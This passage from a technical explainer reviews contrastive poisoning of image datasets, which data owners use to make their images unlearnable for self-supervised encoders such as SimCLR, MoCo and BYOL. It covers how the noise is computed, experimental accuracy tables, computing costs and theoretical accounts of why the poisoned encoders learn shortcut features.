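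The other augmentations work similarly. Saturation changes mix the image with a grey version of it, and contrast changes mix it with the average grey level of the whole picture. After cropping and resizing, each output pixel is a weighted average of nearby input pixels, and those weights are the derivatives. Pixels outside the crop have a derivative of zero. The smallest crops keep 8% of the area, or about 82 of a CIFAR image's 1,024 pixels, so a single view may provide no gradient for most of the noise, and the owner depends on many random crops to cover the picture.

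He, Zha and Katabi wrote their own differentiable versions of these operations. The Kornia library already offered such versions, but it processes images with different software than PyTorch, the framework they used for training, does. Matching PyTorch's processing kept the noise fitted to the transformations that a victim would apply.

Indirect evidence that the augmentations matter comes from the augmented error-minimising noise of Wang, Zhu and Gao, who also carried gradients through the augmentations. Raising the augmentation strength from 0 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the SimCLR default, cut SimCLR's accuracy from 83.5% to 64.1%. Strengths of 0.4 and 0.6 lowered it further, to 56.7% and 52.4%. This noise was computed with a different loss from CP's, so the figures do not measure how much less effective CP would be without this step.

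### Gradients through the momentum encoder

The second step applies to MoCo and BYOL, which pass one view of an image through the main encoder and the other through the momentum encoder. Ordinary training treats the momentum encoder's output as a constant, so the gradient reaches only the main encoder's weights.

An owner who computes noise with the same rule loses part of the gradient. Let $q$ be the output of the main branch for one view and $k$ the output of the momentum branch for the other. The noise is present in both views, so

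$$\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial q}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\top}\nabla_q\mathcal{L} + \left(\frac{\partial k}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\top}\nabla_k\mathcal{L}$$

and treating $k$ as a constant deletes the second term. The noise then changes so as to bring $q$ closer to $k$, without regard to the fact that changing the noise also moves $k$. He, Zha and Katabi keep both terms. They still leave the momentum encoder's weights to the usual averaging, and the gradient passes through it only to reach the pixels.

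He, Zha and Katabi measured the effect by making CIFAR-10 poisons with one branch and with both, then training victims on each. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in percent when the owner and victim use the same algorithm.

| Poison | Gradient through main encoder only | Gradient through both |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise, MoCo | 74.8 | 55.1 |
| Class-wise, MoCo | 71.6 | 61.9 |
| Sample-wise, BYOL | 79.9 | 59.6 |
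| Class-wise, BYOL | 66.7 | 56.9 |

Including the gradient through the second branch lowers the victim's accuracy by about 20 more points for sample-wise noise and about 10 more for class-wise noise. It also makes the sample-wise MoCo poison more harmful to SimCLR, which has no momentum encoder, reducing its accuracy from 65.9% to 54.9%. The fuller gradient therefore apparently produces better noise in general.

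Even with both branches, MoCo and BYOL were harder to poison than SimCLR in these experiments. He, Zha and Katabi think this is because the noise has to make two views look alike to two different networks. The momentum encoder lags behind the main encoder by roughly $1/(1-m)$ updates, or about 100 for their MoCo setting ($m = 0.99$) and about 1,000 for their BYOL setting ($m = 0.999$).

### How much damage it does

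In the main experiments, the owner and the victim both use a ResNet-18 and the same contrastive algorithm. The owner poisons every training image within the 8/255 budget. The victim trains for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) on the two CIFAR datasets and for 200 on ImageNet-100. A clean probe then measures the encoder. The table includes results for random noise of the same size and for an error-maximising attack on the contrastive loss, which He, Zha and Katabi tested in the earlier version of the paper. All figures are percentages of clean test images classified correctly.

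| Dataset and algorithm | No poison | Random noise | Error-maximising | Sample-wise CP | Class-wise CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 91.8 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 44.9 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo | 91.8 | 90.1 | 82.7 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 92.2 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 59.6 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 63.6 | 58.5 | 46.9 | 19.9 | 34.7 |
| CIFAR-100, MoCo | 65.2 | 59.8 | 46.7 | 21.8 | 41.9 |
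| CIFAR-100, BYOL | 65.3 | 61.0 | 51.5 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 69.3 | 67.5 | 59.1 | 48.2 | 55.6 |

Random noise lowers SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 points, while sample-wise CP lowers it by 46.9, so almost all of the harm comes from the pattern of the noise. The attack is much weaker on ImageNet-100, where SimCLR loses 21 points and keeps about 70% of its original accuracy. ImageNet-100 has larger images, but the batches were also smaller (128 instead of 512) and the training shorter, so it is hard to say what makes the difference.

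The error-maximising attack follows the recipe of Fowl and colleagues, but its 200 steps increase a contrastive loss. This kind of noise is among the strongest against supervised learners, but here it lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 8 to 12 points. A likely reason is that contrastive training has no labels that the victim could wrongly associate with the planted features, and noise that made one frozen encoder fail to match views of the same image gives a new encoder nothing easy to learn.

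The sample-wise noise also works when the victim keeps SimCLR but changes the network. He, Zha and Katabi made the poison with a ResNet-18 and trained four other architectures on it. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 35.1% for VGG-19, from 92.8% to 49.1% for ResNet-50, from 93.5% to 48.4% for DenseNet-121, and from 89.4% to 42.6% for MobileNetV2. The poison weakens little if the owner guesses the wrong network, but it can weaken much more if the owner guesses the wrong algorithm, especially with sample-wise noise.

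Two other groups have rerun sample-wise CP on CIFAR-10, and both found it stronger than He, Zha and Katabi had reported:

| Algorithm of owner and victim | He, Zha and Katabi | Wang, Zhu and Gao | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 44.9 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| MoCo | 55.1 | 47.9 | 44.8 |
| BYOL | 59.6 | 41.8 | 53.8 |

The poisoned probe that Wang, Zhu and Gao used probably does not explain the gap, because they found that CP does similar damage under either kind of probe. SimCLR is still the most vulnerable of the three in both reruns. But the order of MoCo and BYOL changes, and BYOL does only three points better than SimCLR in Wang, Zhu and Gao's tests, so a momentum encoder may protect less than it first seemed to.

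Some later attacks do more damage to SimCLR. In tests by Wang, Zhu and Gao, CP lowered SimCLR's accuracy to 38.7%, while an attack by Liu and colleagues that alternates between a contrastive and a supervised loss lowered it to 31.4%. Untargeted error-maximising noise, computed with strong augmentation, lowered it to 32.3%. A 2026 attack that Zhu and colleagues adapted from supervised learning lowered SimCLR's accuracy only to 52.8%.

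### Damage on datasets that nobody poisoned

People often pretrain an encoder on one collection of images and then use it for a different task. He, Zha and Katabi tested this case by training SimCLR on poisoned images and then fitting the linear probe to different, clean datasets. One was STL-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals and 5,000 labelled training images.

| Pretraining images | Dataset for the probe | No poison | Sample-wise CP | Class-wise CP |
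|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 47.2 | 16.7 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 78.2 | 43.1 | 58.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.5 | 59.9 | 62.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | STL-10 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 71.6 |

The sample-wise poison on CIFAR-10 removes nearly two thirds of the encoder's accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The probe in this test never saw a poisoned image, so it could not have learned to associate the noise with a label, and the damage must be in the encoder. CP differs in this respect from the error-maximising supervised poisons, which did less harm to SimCLR when Wang, Zhu and Gao replaced the poisoned probe with a clean one.

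The result is useful to data owners, who rarely know what a scraper wants their images for. But the protection is partial. An encoder pretrained on poisoned ImageNet-100 images still reaches 67.8% on STL-10, which may be good enough for some purposes.

### Computing cost

CP takes a lot of computation because the owner has to do about as much work as the victim. He, Zha and Katabi needed 8 to 12 hours on four Titan Xp graphics processors to poison CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, while training a victim took 8 to 10 hours. For ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training images, computing the noise took 20 to 30 hours on four V100 processors, and training the victim took 15 to 20. If the time grew in proportion to the number of images, poisoning the full ImageNet would take about 200 to 300 hours on the four V100s.

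Wang, Zhu and Gao found that generating the SimCLR version of CP for CIFAR images took 48 hours on a single RTX 3090. Their own augmented error-minimising noise took 2.7 hours on the same GPU. CP lowered SimCLR's accuracy by about 14 points more than that noise did, but took about 18 times as long to generate. Wang, Zhu and Gao attribute the running time to the large batches and long training that contrastive learning needs. It would be the biggest problem for a social media firm, which would have to keep generating noise as users upload new pictures.

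## What a poisoned encoder learns

Training on images with contrastive poison (CP) appears to go well, because the loss falls and the encoder learns to give nearly identical features to two augmented views of the same training image. With clean images, an encoder has to match the views by something in the picture, such as the outline of a wing. According to He, Zha and Katabi, CP adds noise that survives cropping and recolouring, so the encoder can match the views by the noise and learn much less about the picture. Clean test images do not contain the noise, and the encoder handles them badly.

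### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Suppose an encoder can compute two sets of features, each a vector of length one:

- Content features describe the picture. The two views show different crops in different colours, so their content features lie 0.40 apart.
- Noise features respond only to the poison. The poison looks almost the same in both views, so their noise features lie 0.02 apart.

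The encoder outputs both sets side by side, scaled so that the whole output has length one. Let $w$ be the noise features' share of the squared length. The alignment loss, with the usual $\alpha = 2$, is the squared distance between the two outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = (1-w)\times 0.40^2 + w\times 0.02^2 = 0.16 - 0.1596\,w$$

The loss falls steadily as $w$ grows, so alignment favours an encoder that uses only the noise. On a clean image, the noise features have no poison to respond to. Suppose their outputs for the two views are then unrelated and lie at right angles, which makes the squared distance 2. The losses become:

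| Noise share $w$ | Alignment loss, poisoned images | Alignment loss, clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 2.00 |

Compared with an encoder that uses only content, the encoder with $w = 0.9$ has about a tenth of the alignment loss on poisoned images and about eleven times the loss on clean ones.

Uniformity does not necessarily prevent the encoder from learning noise features instead of content features. If every image has its own noise pattern, the noise features can spread over the sphere as evenly as content features would. Class-wise noise gives every image of a class the same pattern, so its features cannot spread as evenly, and the encoder still needs some content features.

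The advantage of the noise looks smaller in the InfoNCE loss itself. With 1,022 negatives at right angles to the image and a temperature of 0.5, the loss is 6.93 for guessing, 5.10 for content features alone and 4.94 for noise features alone. Learning content first would therefore give most of the reduction. The order of learning probably matters more than the final difference. A network with random weights takes a long time to learn what wings look like, but the owner has tuned the noise to be easy to learn from the start. Once the noise has reduced the loss to 4.94, the lowest value possible in this example, learning content cannot reduce it further.

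Wang, Zhu and Gao tracked SimCLR's test accuracy during training on images poisoned with their own attacks. The encoder may have been slightly useful in the first few epochs, but its accuracy then dropped quickly and recovered slowly through the middle and later stages of training. These attacks use supervised losses with strong augmentation, so accuracy may change differently under CP.

### Poisoned pairs match, clean pairs do not

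He, Zha and Katabi looked for the shortcut by training SimCLR on CIFAR-10 images with class-wise CP. Throughout training, they computed the alignment and uniformity losses on both the poisoned images and the clean originals. The alignment loss was far lower on the poisoned images, so they concluded that the noise had made the alignment part of the task easy.

They also measured the cosine distance between the features of two views, which is one minus their cosine similarity. For poisoned images the distance was always close to zero. For clean images it was sometimes as large as one, which means that the two feature vectors lay at right angles, as if the views came from unrelated pictures. Because the vectors have length one, this distance converts directly into the alignment loss:

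$$\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert_2^2 = 2 - 2f(x)^\top f(x^+) = 2\times\text{cosine distance}$$

A clean pair at distance one therefore contributes 2 to the alignment loss, the worst value in the table above. Many clean pairs matched better.

Sample-wise CP produced the same pattern, with a larger gap between the poisoned and clean alignment losses. It also lowered SimCLR's accuracy more than class-wise CP did. This is consistent with the shortcut causing the damage, but the comparison covers only two poisons.

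A gap alone would be weak evidence, because any encoder may match the images it trained on slightly better than altered versions of them. Showing that the gap matters requires comparing CP with poisons that do not harm the encoder, which Wang, Zhu and Gao later did. That comparison is easier to understand given that contrastive encoders ignore image content in favour of easier signals even when nobody has optimised those signals against them.

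### Feature suppression

When several features would help with a task, a network may use some and ignore the rest. Researchers call this feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied it by adding a signal whose size they could control:

1. Draw a random integer for each image.
2. Write it in binary, and store each bit as an extra channel next to red, green and blue. Every pixel in that channel has the same value.
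3. Augment only the colour channels, so that both views of an image carry exactly the same bits.
4. Train a contrastive encoder on the result and measure its features with a linear probe.

A few added bits were enough to disable contrastive learning on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With fewer than 15 bits, the CIFAR-10 encoder ignored the colour channels completely. Changing the contrastive loss or batch size did not prevent the collapse, and neither did MoCo's queue of negatives. A lower temperature helped slightly but gave worse features when no bits were added. In a preliminary test, BYOL had the same problem, so the cause is not specific to methods that use negatives.

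Fifteen bits are enough because they allow 32,768 different codes. In a batch of 512 images, the chance that a given image shares its code with another is about 511/32,768, or 1.6%, so the encoder can almost always find the matching view from the code alone. Larger batches would produce more shared codes, but each extra bit doubles the number of codes and therefore the batch size required. Chen, Luo and Li estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

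The bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder of similar size, which compresses an image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from it. Its loss depends on how well it rebuilds the image, so copying the bits correctly is not enough. Since the images and model size were similar, the comparison suggests that the weakness comes from the matching task.

We can think of random bits as an idealised poison because they pass through augmentation unchanged and contain no information about the class. CP's signal, by contrast, has to fit into the ordinary colour channels, stay within 8/255 and survive the augmentations. This may be why CP damages SimCLR without disabling it completely.

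Ordinary image content can also suppress other content. Chen, Luo and Li placed two handwritten digits on one canvas, kept the first at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the second. The table shows how well a probe could read the first digit.

| Size of the larger digit | SimCLR, accuracy on the smaller digit (%) | Supervised network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| 40 × 40 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
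| 50 × 50 | 87.5 | 99.2 |
| 60 × 60 | 24.9 | 99.1 |
| 80 × 80 | 20.3 | 99.0 |

An untrained network scored about 16.5%, so SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit once the other was large enough, because the larger digit already identified the image.

#### Why a low loss does not prevent it

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves that better optimisation need not make the encoder learn every useful feature. The paper defines a feature as suppressed if the distribution of the encoder's outputs is the same whatever value the feature takes. The proof assumes that each image is generated from several independent features $z^1,\dots,z^n$, each uniformly distributed over the sphere on which the encoder's outputs lie. It also assumes that augmentation never makes two different images look the same and that the number of negatives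 is unlimited.

The proof constructs an encoder that outputs a single feature, $f(x) = z^k$, for every view of an image:

1. All views of an image get the same output, so the alignment loss is zero.
2. The feature $z^k$ is uniform over the sphere, so the uniformity loss is also as low as possible.
3. The encoder therefore minimises the InfoNCE loss, whichever feature $k$ it outputs.
4. The features are independent, so the output contains no information about any feature other than $z^k$.

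If $z^1$ is the picture's content and $z^2$ is the noise, an encoder that outputs only the noise has the same loss as one that outputs only the content. This result depends on strong assumptions, especially that each feature alone is varied enough to fill the sphere. Real augmentations disturb the content more than they disturb the noise from a successful poison, so encoding the noise gives a lower loss.

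An encoder with a lower training loss can even learn worse features. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on synthetic images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. A victim who monitors only the training loss would therefore have little warning of poisoning.

The theorem shows that good and bad encoders can have the same loss, but it does not say which one training will find. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied this for a linear encoder $f(x) = Wx + b$ and a close relative of InfoNCE. In one of their theorems, each image has an irrelevant feature of its own, which augmentation leaves intact, while augmentation slightly disturbs the class feature, a direction $v_1$ in the input. Among all encoders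 that minimise the loss, the one with the smallest weights then satisfies

$$\lVert W v_1\rVert = 0$$

so its output does not depend on the class feature at all. Giving the encoder more output dimensions does not help. The smallest weights stand in for the known tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions, and nobody has proved that deep contrastive encoders behave in the same way.

More output dimensions help when the irrelevant signal is small. After adding one random bit to CIFAR-100 images, Xue and colleagues raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 11.7% to 38.5% by widening a ResNet-18, which also enlarged its output. Sample-wise CP is closer to the harder case, because every image has its own pattern and the pattern survives augmentation better than the content does. A ResNet-50's feature vector is four times as long as a ResNet-18's, but it did only about four points better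 on poisoned images. This is consistent with the theorem, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

### Alignment and uniformity gaps across sixteen attacks

The comparison with harmless poisons comes from Wang, Zhu and Gao. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 images poisoned by each of 16 attacks, then computed two gaps for each encoder:

$$\text{alignment gap} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\text{clean}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\text{poisoned}), \qquad \text{uniformity gap} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}(\text{clean}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}(\text{poisoned})$$

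A large positive gap means the encoder does the contrastive task much better on poisoned images than on clean ones. The last two rows of the table show attacks that build on CP and also use labels.

| Poison | Alignment gap | Uniformity gap | SimCLR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 0.05 | 0.03 | 89.0 |
| Nine other label-based attacks | 0.01 to 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.13 | 86.1 to 90.6 |
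| Error-maximising, targeted | 0.18 | 0.44 | 48.4 |
| Error-maximising, untargeted | 0.17 | 0.77 | 41.5 |
| Error-maximising, self-ensemble | 0.24 | 0.25 | 37.3 |
| CP | 0.55 | 0.87 | 38.7 |
| Transferable unlearnable examples (Ren and colleagues) | 0.30 | 0.76 | 48.1 |
| Transferable poisoning (Liu and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.82 | 31.4 |

CP has the largest gap of both kinds. Squared distance is twice cosine distance, so an alignment gap of 0.55 means that the cosine similarity between two views of an image is on average 0.275 lower for clean images than for poisoned ones. For supervised error-minimising noise, the difference is only 0.025, so the encoder treats clean and poisoned images almost alike.

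The uniformity loss is the logarithm of a measure of how close different images' features are on average. A gap of 0.87 means that this measure is $e^{0.87} \approx 2.4$ times as high for clean images, so their features bunch together more. This seems to add to the alignment explanation, which He, Zha and Katabi based mainly on class-wise noise. Sample-wise noise can help the encoder push different images apart as well as match views of the same image, and clean images get neither benefit.

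#### What the correlations can show

Across the 16 attacks, SimCLR accuracy had a correlation of −0.82 with the alignment gap and −0.88 with the uniformity gap, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell in a straight line as the gap grew. If the attacks were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly −0.55 to −0.94 and −0.68 to −0.96, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the correlations.

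The attacks are not a random sample, however, and several are variants of one another. Ten leave accuracy above 86% and the other six bring it below 49%, and most of the correlation comes from the difference between these two clusters. Within the ten weak attacks, the correlations computed from the published figures are only about −0.18 for alignment and −0.36 for uniformity. Within the six strong ones, they are about −0.61 and −0.17. With so few attacks in each cluster, none of these four values differs reliably from zero.

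The gaps therefore distinguish attacks that work from attacks that fail, but they are little help in ranking the strong attacks. The self-ensemble attack has less than half of CP's alignment gap and less than a third of its uniformity gap, yet it lowers SimCLR's accuracy slightly more than CP does.

Better evidence comes from changing one attack gradually. Wang, Zhu and Gao did this with their augmented error-minimising noise, measuring the gaps at each augmentation strength:

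| Augmentation strength | Alignment gap | Uniformity gap | SimCLR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 83.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 64.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 56.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 52.4 |

Both gaps grew at every step as accuracy fell, so differences between the 16 attacks' methods cannot be the only reason for the relation. This does not prove that a larger gap causes the damage, because stronger augmentation also changes the noise in other ways.

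### Damaged features and shifted features

A large gap shows that the encoder gives clean and poisoned images different features. It does not show that the features of clean images are bad, since a poisoned probe can fail whether those features are good or bad. Wang, Zhu and Gao attribute the link between gaps and accuracy solely to the difference between clean and poisoned features.

Another invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an encoder gives each image two numbers, with clean cats at $(1, 1)$ and clean dogs at $(-1, -1)$. An error-maximising poison adds strong dog-like traces to cats and strong cat-like traces to dogs, which moves the poisoned cats to $(1, -3)$ and the poisoned dogs to $(-1, 3)$. The linear classifier that best separates the poisoned animals computes the first number minus three times the second, and predicts "cat" if the result is positive. For a clean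 cat the result is $1 - 3 = -2$, so it predicts "dog". It also misclassifies every clean dog, although a classifier trained on clean features would classify all the clean animals correctly.

Suppose a contrastive poison has left the encoder with only noise features. The encoder then maps clean images of cats and dogs to scattered points unrelated to their class. No classifier can separate the two classes, whether it trains on clean or poisoned images.

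The clean probe distinguishes these two kinds of damage because it reduces the harm from error-maximising noise but does little against CP. Wang, Zhu and Gao found that the attack by Ren and colleagues behaves like CP in this respect, while the augmented attacks, which use supervised losses, behave like error-maximising noise. They concluded that contrastive error-minimising noise disrupts the encoder itself.

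Comparing their poisoned-probe results with the clean-probe results of He, Zha and Katabi shows the size of the difference. All figures are SimCLR accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Poison | Clean probe (He, Zha and Katabi) | Poisoned probe (Wang, Zhu and Gao) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| Error-minimising noise | 91.3 | 89.0 |
| Error-maximising noise | 81.5 | 48.4 (targeted), 41.5 (untargeted) |
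| Sample-wise CP | 44.9 | 38.7 |

The two groups trained separate encoders, so small differences mean little. For error-maximising noise, though, the clean probe is at least 33 points higher. It is still about ten points below the result without poison, which suggests that this noise also harms the features somewhat.

The choice of probe may also explain a disagreement between papers. Huang, Styborski and colleagues measured 75.8% accuracy for SimCLR under error-maximising noise, much closer to the clean-probe figure than to the poisoned-probe ones, and they describe their probing as consistent with He, Zha and Katabi's. Neither kind of probe explains their CIFAR-10 result for CP, where SimCLR kept 73.1% accuracy, far above the 44.9% and 38.7% in the table. They found CP much stronger on ImageNet-100, where accuracy was 18.8%, but they poisoned only a fifth of that dataset to save computing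 time. If the victim trained on that fifth alone, some of the loss would come from having fewer images.

The gaps cannot replace a clean probe. Untargeted error-maximising noise has a uniformity gap of 0.77, almost the same as the 0.76 for the attack by Ren and colleagues, but a clean probe reduces the damage from the noise and does little against Ren and colleagues' attack. Both attacks move clean features away from poisoned ones, but only Ren and colleagues' seems to remove most of the class information.

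How much this difference matters to a data owner depends on what the scraper already has. Even without clean copies of the owner's images, a scraper could pretrain on a million poisoned photographs and then fit a linear classifier to a few thousand clean, labelled pictures from another source. If the poison only shifts the features, this could recover much of the lost accuracy. CP kept more of its effect when He, Zha and Katabi fitted the linear classifier to other datasets.

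## Why contrastive poisons are hard to separate by class

A linear classifier can usually predict an image's class from the noise that a supervised poison adds to it. This seems not to hold for contrastive poison (CP) with a separate pattern for each image, because the contrastive loss does not favor noise that reveals the class. But there is little direct evidence for this, and separability does not fully explain why even supervised poisons work.

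### Measuring separability

Yu and colleagues measured separability by fitting a linear classifier to the noise alone. With weights $W$, offsets $b$, and the perturbations $\delta_i$ and labels $y_i$ of $N$ training images, the score is the classifier's best training accuracy:

$$\text{separability} = \max_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k\,(W\delta_i+b)_k = y_i\right]$$

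At 100%, the noise is linearly separable. The test uses no held-out data because it only asks whether such a classifier exists.

On CIFAR-10 the classifier has 30,720 weights and can fit some labels by chance, so it scores above 10% even on random noise. A rough calculation gives about 28% for a least-squares classifier on 50,000 random patterns. Papers report between 46.5% and 53.9% on clean images. The published scores are lower bounds, because training may stop before it finds the best classifier.

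DeepConfuse and the neural tangent attack scored 100% in this test, as did error-minimising noise. Yu and colleagues considered whether the networks used to make the noise were responsible, since networks with the common ReLU activation compute functions made of linear pieces. When they replaced ReLU with tanh, which is smooth, simple models could still fit the noise easily.

### What each loss rewards

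A linear network shows why supervised noise clusters by class. Let $w_k$ be the weights for class $k$ and $p_k$ the probability that the network gives that class. The direction that lowers the cross-entropy loss fastest is

$$-\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

Early in training, the probabilities are all close to 1/10, so the direction is nearly the same for every image of class $y$. The owner computes a separate perturbation for each image, but the perturbations for all dog images point in roughly the same direction. In a deep network, the direction also depends on the image, which makes the perturbations less alike.

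Poison patterns from the same class do not need to be very alike for a linear classifier to separate the classes. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.123 between sample-wise error-minimising patterns from the same class, and 0.002 between patterns from different classes. Suppose each pattern has length one and consists of a part shared by the class and a random part of its own. A similarity of 0.123 means that the shared part has a length of $\sqrt{0.123}\approx 0.35$. A random pattern in 3,072 dimensions typically extends only $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.018$ in any given direction, so the shared part is nearly 20 times as long. Real noise is smoother than this model assumes, which reduces the advantage, but the shared part is still large enough for a linear classifier to use.

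For InfoNCE, the corresponding direction for the feature vector $z$ of one view is

$$-\nabla_z\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[(1-q_+)\,z^+ - \sum_j q_j\,z_j^-\right]$$

where $q_+$ is the probability that the loss assigns to the correct match $z^+$, and $q_j$ is the probability it assigns to the negative $z_j^-$. The label does not appear. The noise changes so as to move $z$ towards the other view of the same image and away from the other images in the batch. Images of the same class often look the most similar, which gives them large values of $q_j$, so the loss may push hardest against noise that makes a class look uniform. BYOL has no negatives and does not push in this way, but it does not reward class information either.

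Noise computed without labels can still contain information about the class. The owner fits each noise pattern to its picture, and pictures of dogs resemble each other, so their patterns could also have something in common, though this has to be measured.

### Plots and measurements

He, Zha and Katabi say that the noise they generated against SimCLR is not linearly separable. Their evidence is a t-SNE plot in which the classes overlap, while supervised noise forms a cluster for each class. Ren and colleagues found the same overlap when they reproduced CP. Their own method adds a penalty for overlap between classes, and its noise formed separate clusters.

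A t-SNE plot places high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close together. It can miss a small difference that a linear classifier would find. Suppose random patterns of unit length differ by class in only one of their 3,072 values, which is 0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other. A linear classifier can use this value to separate the classes perfectly. But two patterns from different classes are on average only about 0.25% further apart than two from the same class, while distances vary by about 1% by chance, so the plot would probably show the two classes mixed together.

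Ren and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE does not accurately represent the high-dimensional space. In their plots, some points of supervised error-minimising noise also lie among points of other classes, even though linear classifiers fit that noise almost perfectly.

Zhu, Yu and Gao provide a better measurement. They fitted a linear classifier and a two-layer network to poisoned CIFAR-10 images, using both the pictures and the noise. The table gives training accuracy in percent.

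| Training images | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.5 | 57.3 |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 78.5 | 99.4 |
| Autoregressive noise | 47.0 | 96.8 |
| CP | 47.5 | 56.9 |

CP makes the images no easier to classify with either model. Zhu, Yu and Gao do not state which version of CP they used, but it was almost certainly sample-wise, because the linear classifier scored at least 97% on every class-wise poison they tested.

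A linear classifier can miss separable noise once it is added to an image, so the score for CP noise alone may be higher than the score for CP-poisoned images. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues found that error-maximising noise scored 86.5% alone and 57.0% when added to images, compared with 48.0% for clean images. CP raises the score for images by only one point, so its noise is probably less separable than error-maximising noise. None of these papers gives a figure for CP noise alone.

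A supervised network gives indirect evidence because it tends to learn the noise if the noise predicts the class. The one Ren and colleagues trained on images with sample-wise CP evidently learned from the pictures instead, since it reached 92.9% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 93.8% without poison.

### Class-wise noise is separable and still shortcuts alignment

Class-wise CP has only ten different patterns $v_1,\dots,v_{10}$. If none of them is a weighted sum of the others, some weight matrix $W$ maps each $v_k$ to a vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. A linear classifier can then separate the noise perfectly by class, whatever loss produced it. Yet SimCLR still learns to match views by this noise, as it does with sample-wise CP.

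Zhu, Yu and Gao prove a related result about poisoned images. They consider class-wise noise in which every value is $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. With $N$ images, $C$ classes and $d$ values per image, the poisoned images are linearly separable with probability at least

$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right)$$

For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, this expression is far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. It becomes positive only at a budget of about 73/255. In practice, much less noise is enough. When Zhu, Yu and Gao used the ten patterns as the weights of a linear classifier, it correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 images poisoned at 8/255.

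Separability and the alignment shortcut can therefore occur together or apart:

| Noise | Linear classifier can read the class | Contrastive encoder can match views by it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised error-minimising | Yes | Hardly |
| Class-wise CP | Yes | Yes |
| Sample-wise CP | Apparently not | Yes |
| Random, separate for each image | No | Hardly |

Neither passing nor failing a separability test shows that noise is harmless to a contrastive learner.

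### Separable noise and separable features

The separability of the noise is also a poor guide to how much class information the victim's features retain. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) trained supervised networks on poisoned images, then refitted only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. They did this for the network saved at each epoch and reported the best result. An untrained network reached 36.0% accuracy under the same procedure.

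| Poison | Separability of the noise (%) | Best accuracy after refitting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 100 | 39.6 |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 100 | 70.0 |
| Autoregressive | 39.6 | 58.7 |

Both perfectly separable poisons ruin ordinary supervised training, but one leaves features barely better than an untrained network's, while the other leaves features that support 70% accuracy. With error-maximising noise, the features improved throughout training while the network's own test accuracy stayed low. With autoregressive noise, useful features appeared early and then deteriorated.

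A similar distinction applies to CP. The noise that the owner adds to the pixels is hard to separate by class. Clean images' features are also hard to separate by class in an encoder trained on the poisoned data, but that reflects what the encoder failed to learn from the images.

### Autoregressive noise

Autoregressive noise is the clearest evidence that supervised poisons can work without separable noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured its separability at 39.58%, well below the 53.88% they found for clean images. Zhu, Miao and colleagues found that the noise still reduces a ResNet-18's accuracy to 17.4%.

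In autoregressive noise, each value is a weighted sum of neighbouring values. The weights depend on the class, and the starting values are random. A two-pixel version shows why a linear classifier has trouble:

- For cats, the second value is the negative of the first, so the noise is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$.
- For dogs, the second value equals the first, so the noise is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$.

No straight line separates the cats from the dogs. A network can still tell them apart easily by adding the two values, because the sum is always zero for cats and never zero for dogs. The small filters in a convolutional network can do this kind of check all over an image. The two-layer network in the earlier table also fits the autoregressive images well, reaching 96.8%.

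This suggests a weaker version of the shortcut account, in which the noise has to be easy for the victim's network to learn but does not have to be linearly separable. CP noise would fit this version too, except that the noise has to help a contrastive victim match views.

### Loss of mutual information

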